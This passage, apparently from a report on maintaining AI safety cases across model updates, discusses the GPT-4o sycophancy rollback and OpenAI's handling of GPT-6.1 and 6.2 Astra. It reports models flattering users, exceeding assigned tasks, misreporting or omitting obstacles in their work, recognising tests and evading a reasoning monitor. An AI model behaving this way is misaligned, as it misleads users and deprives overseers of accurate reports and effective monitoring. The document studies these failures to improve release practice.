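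The paper's second argument has a serious weakness because its example requires "no statistically significant degradation" compared with the prior version or an alternative system. That criterion is easier to meet with weak testing, and it allows bio-creep, in which small losses accumulate over successive updates. A non-inferiority test against a fixed reference version would solve both problems. The paper recommends non-inferiority tests in another of its patterns, for comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces.

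The paper's case study of a pilot system for evaluating government tenders also follows that other pattern. GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the AI and human reviewers were inconsistent 2.8% of the time, compared with 3.0% for two humans. The paper concludes that the AI process is no worse and can be safely adopted.

The study shows that people can fill in the template and identify what evidence they need, but its evidence of safety is weaker. A gap of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender out of 200, so it could easily be due to chance. The 5% limit applied to the AI process's own rate rather than to its difference from the human rate, so the process would have passed at 4.9%. Reviewers can also agree on an unfair score. Nobody updated the system during the study, so it doesn't test whether a safety case can stay valid through a change.

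The paper acknowledges that live data could overwhelm the people who maintain a safety case, and that they lack common standards and good software for revising one. False alarms would add to the work. If the five indicators in the table each had a 1% chance of a false alarm every month, there would be about a 45% chance of at least one in a year, and a large developer might have hundreds of indicators.

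Developers can reduce this work by basing part of the safety case on something that updates don't change. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend guarding AI components with simpler systems that engineers can understand and check thoroughly. In the health-advice service, ordinary software could block any dose above the maximum for the patient's age and weight. After each update, the developer would then have to show only that the software still recognises doses in the model's answers, instead of proving again that the model never recommends an excessive dose. But this software can't check whether "rest at home" is good advice.

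### GPT-4o: a release that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. It acknowledges that this could affect people's mental health.

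The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, including tests of the model's behaviour. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, also seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive response from users,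 and later called this "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a staged release, but it mainly measured whether people liked the answers. A sycophantic model would do well on that measure, so a larger or longer trial would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. OpenAI already had enough traffic for a large trial. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so 1% would have been 5 million people.

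| When | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Started the release |
| Friday 25 April | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model was not behaving as intended; changed its instructions late that night to reduce the harm |
| Monday 28 April | Began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours |

The update was fully live for about two days before OpenAI made its first correction, and withdrawing it completely took about two more. The change of instructions was itself a hurried update, but it reduced much of the harm while engineers prepared the slower rollback.

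The decision to release the update did not clearly meet either an equilibrium or a resilience criterion. OpenAI compared the new version with the old one, but mostly on usefulness and popularity, and gave good results on these more weight than a vague warning about its behaviour. The withdrawal came closer to meeting an equilibrium criterion, since OpenAI restored an earlier version whose behaviour it considered more balanced.

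Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. It also said that tests can't catch everything and that it would rely partly on real use to reveal subtle problems, which is a resilience argument. But it didn't say how much harm it would accept before correcting one. Without that figure, or an estimate of how many people the April update harmed, outsiders can't judge whether four days was fast enough.

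### GPT-6.1 Astra: an update that OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Its tests had found a decline before release. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, summarising the Wall Street Journal's report, says that the model did worse than the previous version on two unnamed safety evaluations. The model sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking and failed to report accurately what it had done.

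The update also made the model less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult, according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. A model that works harder to finish a task may also be more willing to exceed its authority. Rai (2026) quotes Jain in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* as saying that safety and alignment involve a trade-off and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

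In effect, OpenAI applied an equilibrium criterion, with the previous version as its reference. The "bar" may also have included a hard limit, but OpenAI has given no figure that would show whether it did. For this kind of fault, holding the model back seems better than releasing it and withdrawing it if problems appear, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, because restoring an old model doesn't recover files that an agent has deleted or reverse messages it has sent.

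OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to the system card, OpenAI's safety report on the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. The blog commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes this passage.

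The omission of obstacles resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 off the market. GPT-6.2 may have been much better here, but outsiders can't check without comparable results for both models. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 was easier to manipulate into breaking its rules, and adjusted when the model refuses high-risk requests. It released GPT-6.2 with its strongest safeguards yet and restricted access to the most permissive settings. So the November decision did not follow a rule that no measure of safety may get worse. OpenAI seems to have accepted some declines because it judged the whole system, including its safeguards, good enough.

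Even the similar scores are hard to interpret. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests that it recognises, an equal score could hide worse behaviour in ordinary use. In some tests, the new model was also better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. Thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, which is a reasonable suspicion, but the scores alone can't confirm it. Monitoring the model's real work would give better evidence, if the monitors check its actions as well as its written reasoning.

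### When rollback fails

A rollback works only if the old version still suits the people and software around it. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI advises developers moving to the new model to reconsider instructions such as "be concise", because that model writes more briefly by default. If the health-advice developer deleted that instruction and later restored the old model, users might miss warnings in the longer answers. Nobody would have tested the old model with the new instructions. The developer should therefore save and restore the model, instructions, filters and tools together.

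Withdrawing an update can also disrupt tasks in progress. Since GPT-6.2, OpenAI's developer interface discards the model's earlier reasoning when a customer switches to an older version partway through a conversation. An agent halfway through a long job might then repeat a step or lose the record of why it had avoided one. Staff could let low-risk jobs finish on the new version and restart the others from the beginning.

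The old version may also have known flaws. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, its customers kept GPT-6 Astra. According to Mint, the UK's AI Security Institute had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. Going further back would have meant losing two generations of improvements, including better results on OpenAI's tests of whether models stay within scope.

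Sometimes it is better to withdraw only part of an update. Suppose a new version of the health-advice service has a rate of 0.6 for most questions but 50 for questions about insulin, which make up 2% of the total. Its overall rate is about 1.6, which exceeds the hard limit. Restoring the old version would bring the rate back to 1.0. Keeping the new version and sending the 55 daily questions about insulin to nurses would reduce the rate to about 0.6, if the nurses have time and answer safely.

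A developer can't withdraw copies of a model once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Marketing AI Institute quotes a commentator who made this point about the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI could reverse only because the model ran on its own systems. A developer can publish a corrected model and warn users, but some will not switch. In the earlier example, clinics' copies caused 800 extra harmful answers a year. Even if clinics replaced half of the remaining copies every year, the faulty ones would cause about 1,150 more of these answers before they disappeared.

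After a successful rollback, staff still have to find and warn the people who got bad advice. In three days of full release, the bad update gives about 41 seriously harmful answers among 8,220. The automated marker might help find them, but it missed too many of these errors in the test before release. A staged release at 5% would produce only 411 answers in the same three days, and the nurse would already have read them all.

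A faulty version can affect its successors. If users gave sycophantic answers a thumbs-up and the developer trained the next model on those ratings, the new model could learn the same fault. Staff should label all data collected while a bad version was live and keep it out of training until they have checked it.

### Before the next attempt

After a withdrawal, the developer should find out what caused the fault and why its tests and staff missed it. OpenAI did part of this for GPT-4o. It published its explanation within a week and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retested methods people had used to get around its models' safeguards. Such tests help prevent a known fault from returning, but they become less useful for finding new faults if engineers train the model on similar examples.

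Each new attempt also needs a full test, which counts towards the twelve a year in the health-advice service's specification. If a version fails during staged release, the repaired version should start again at 5% of traffic, even if the release is late.
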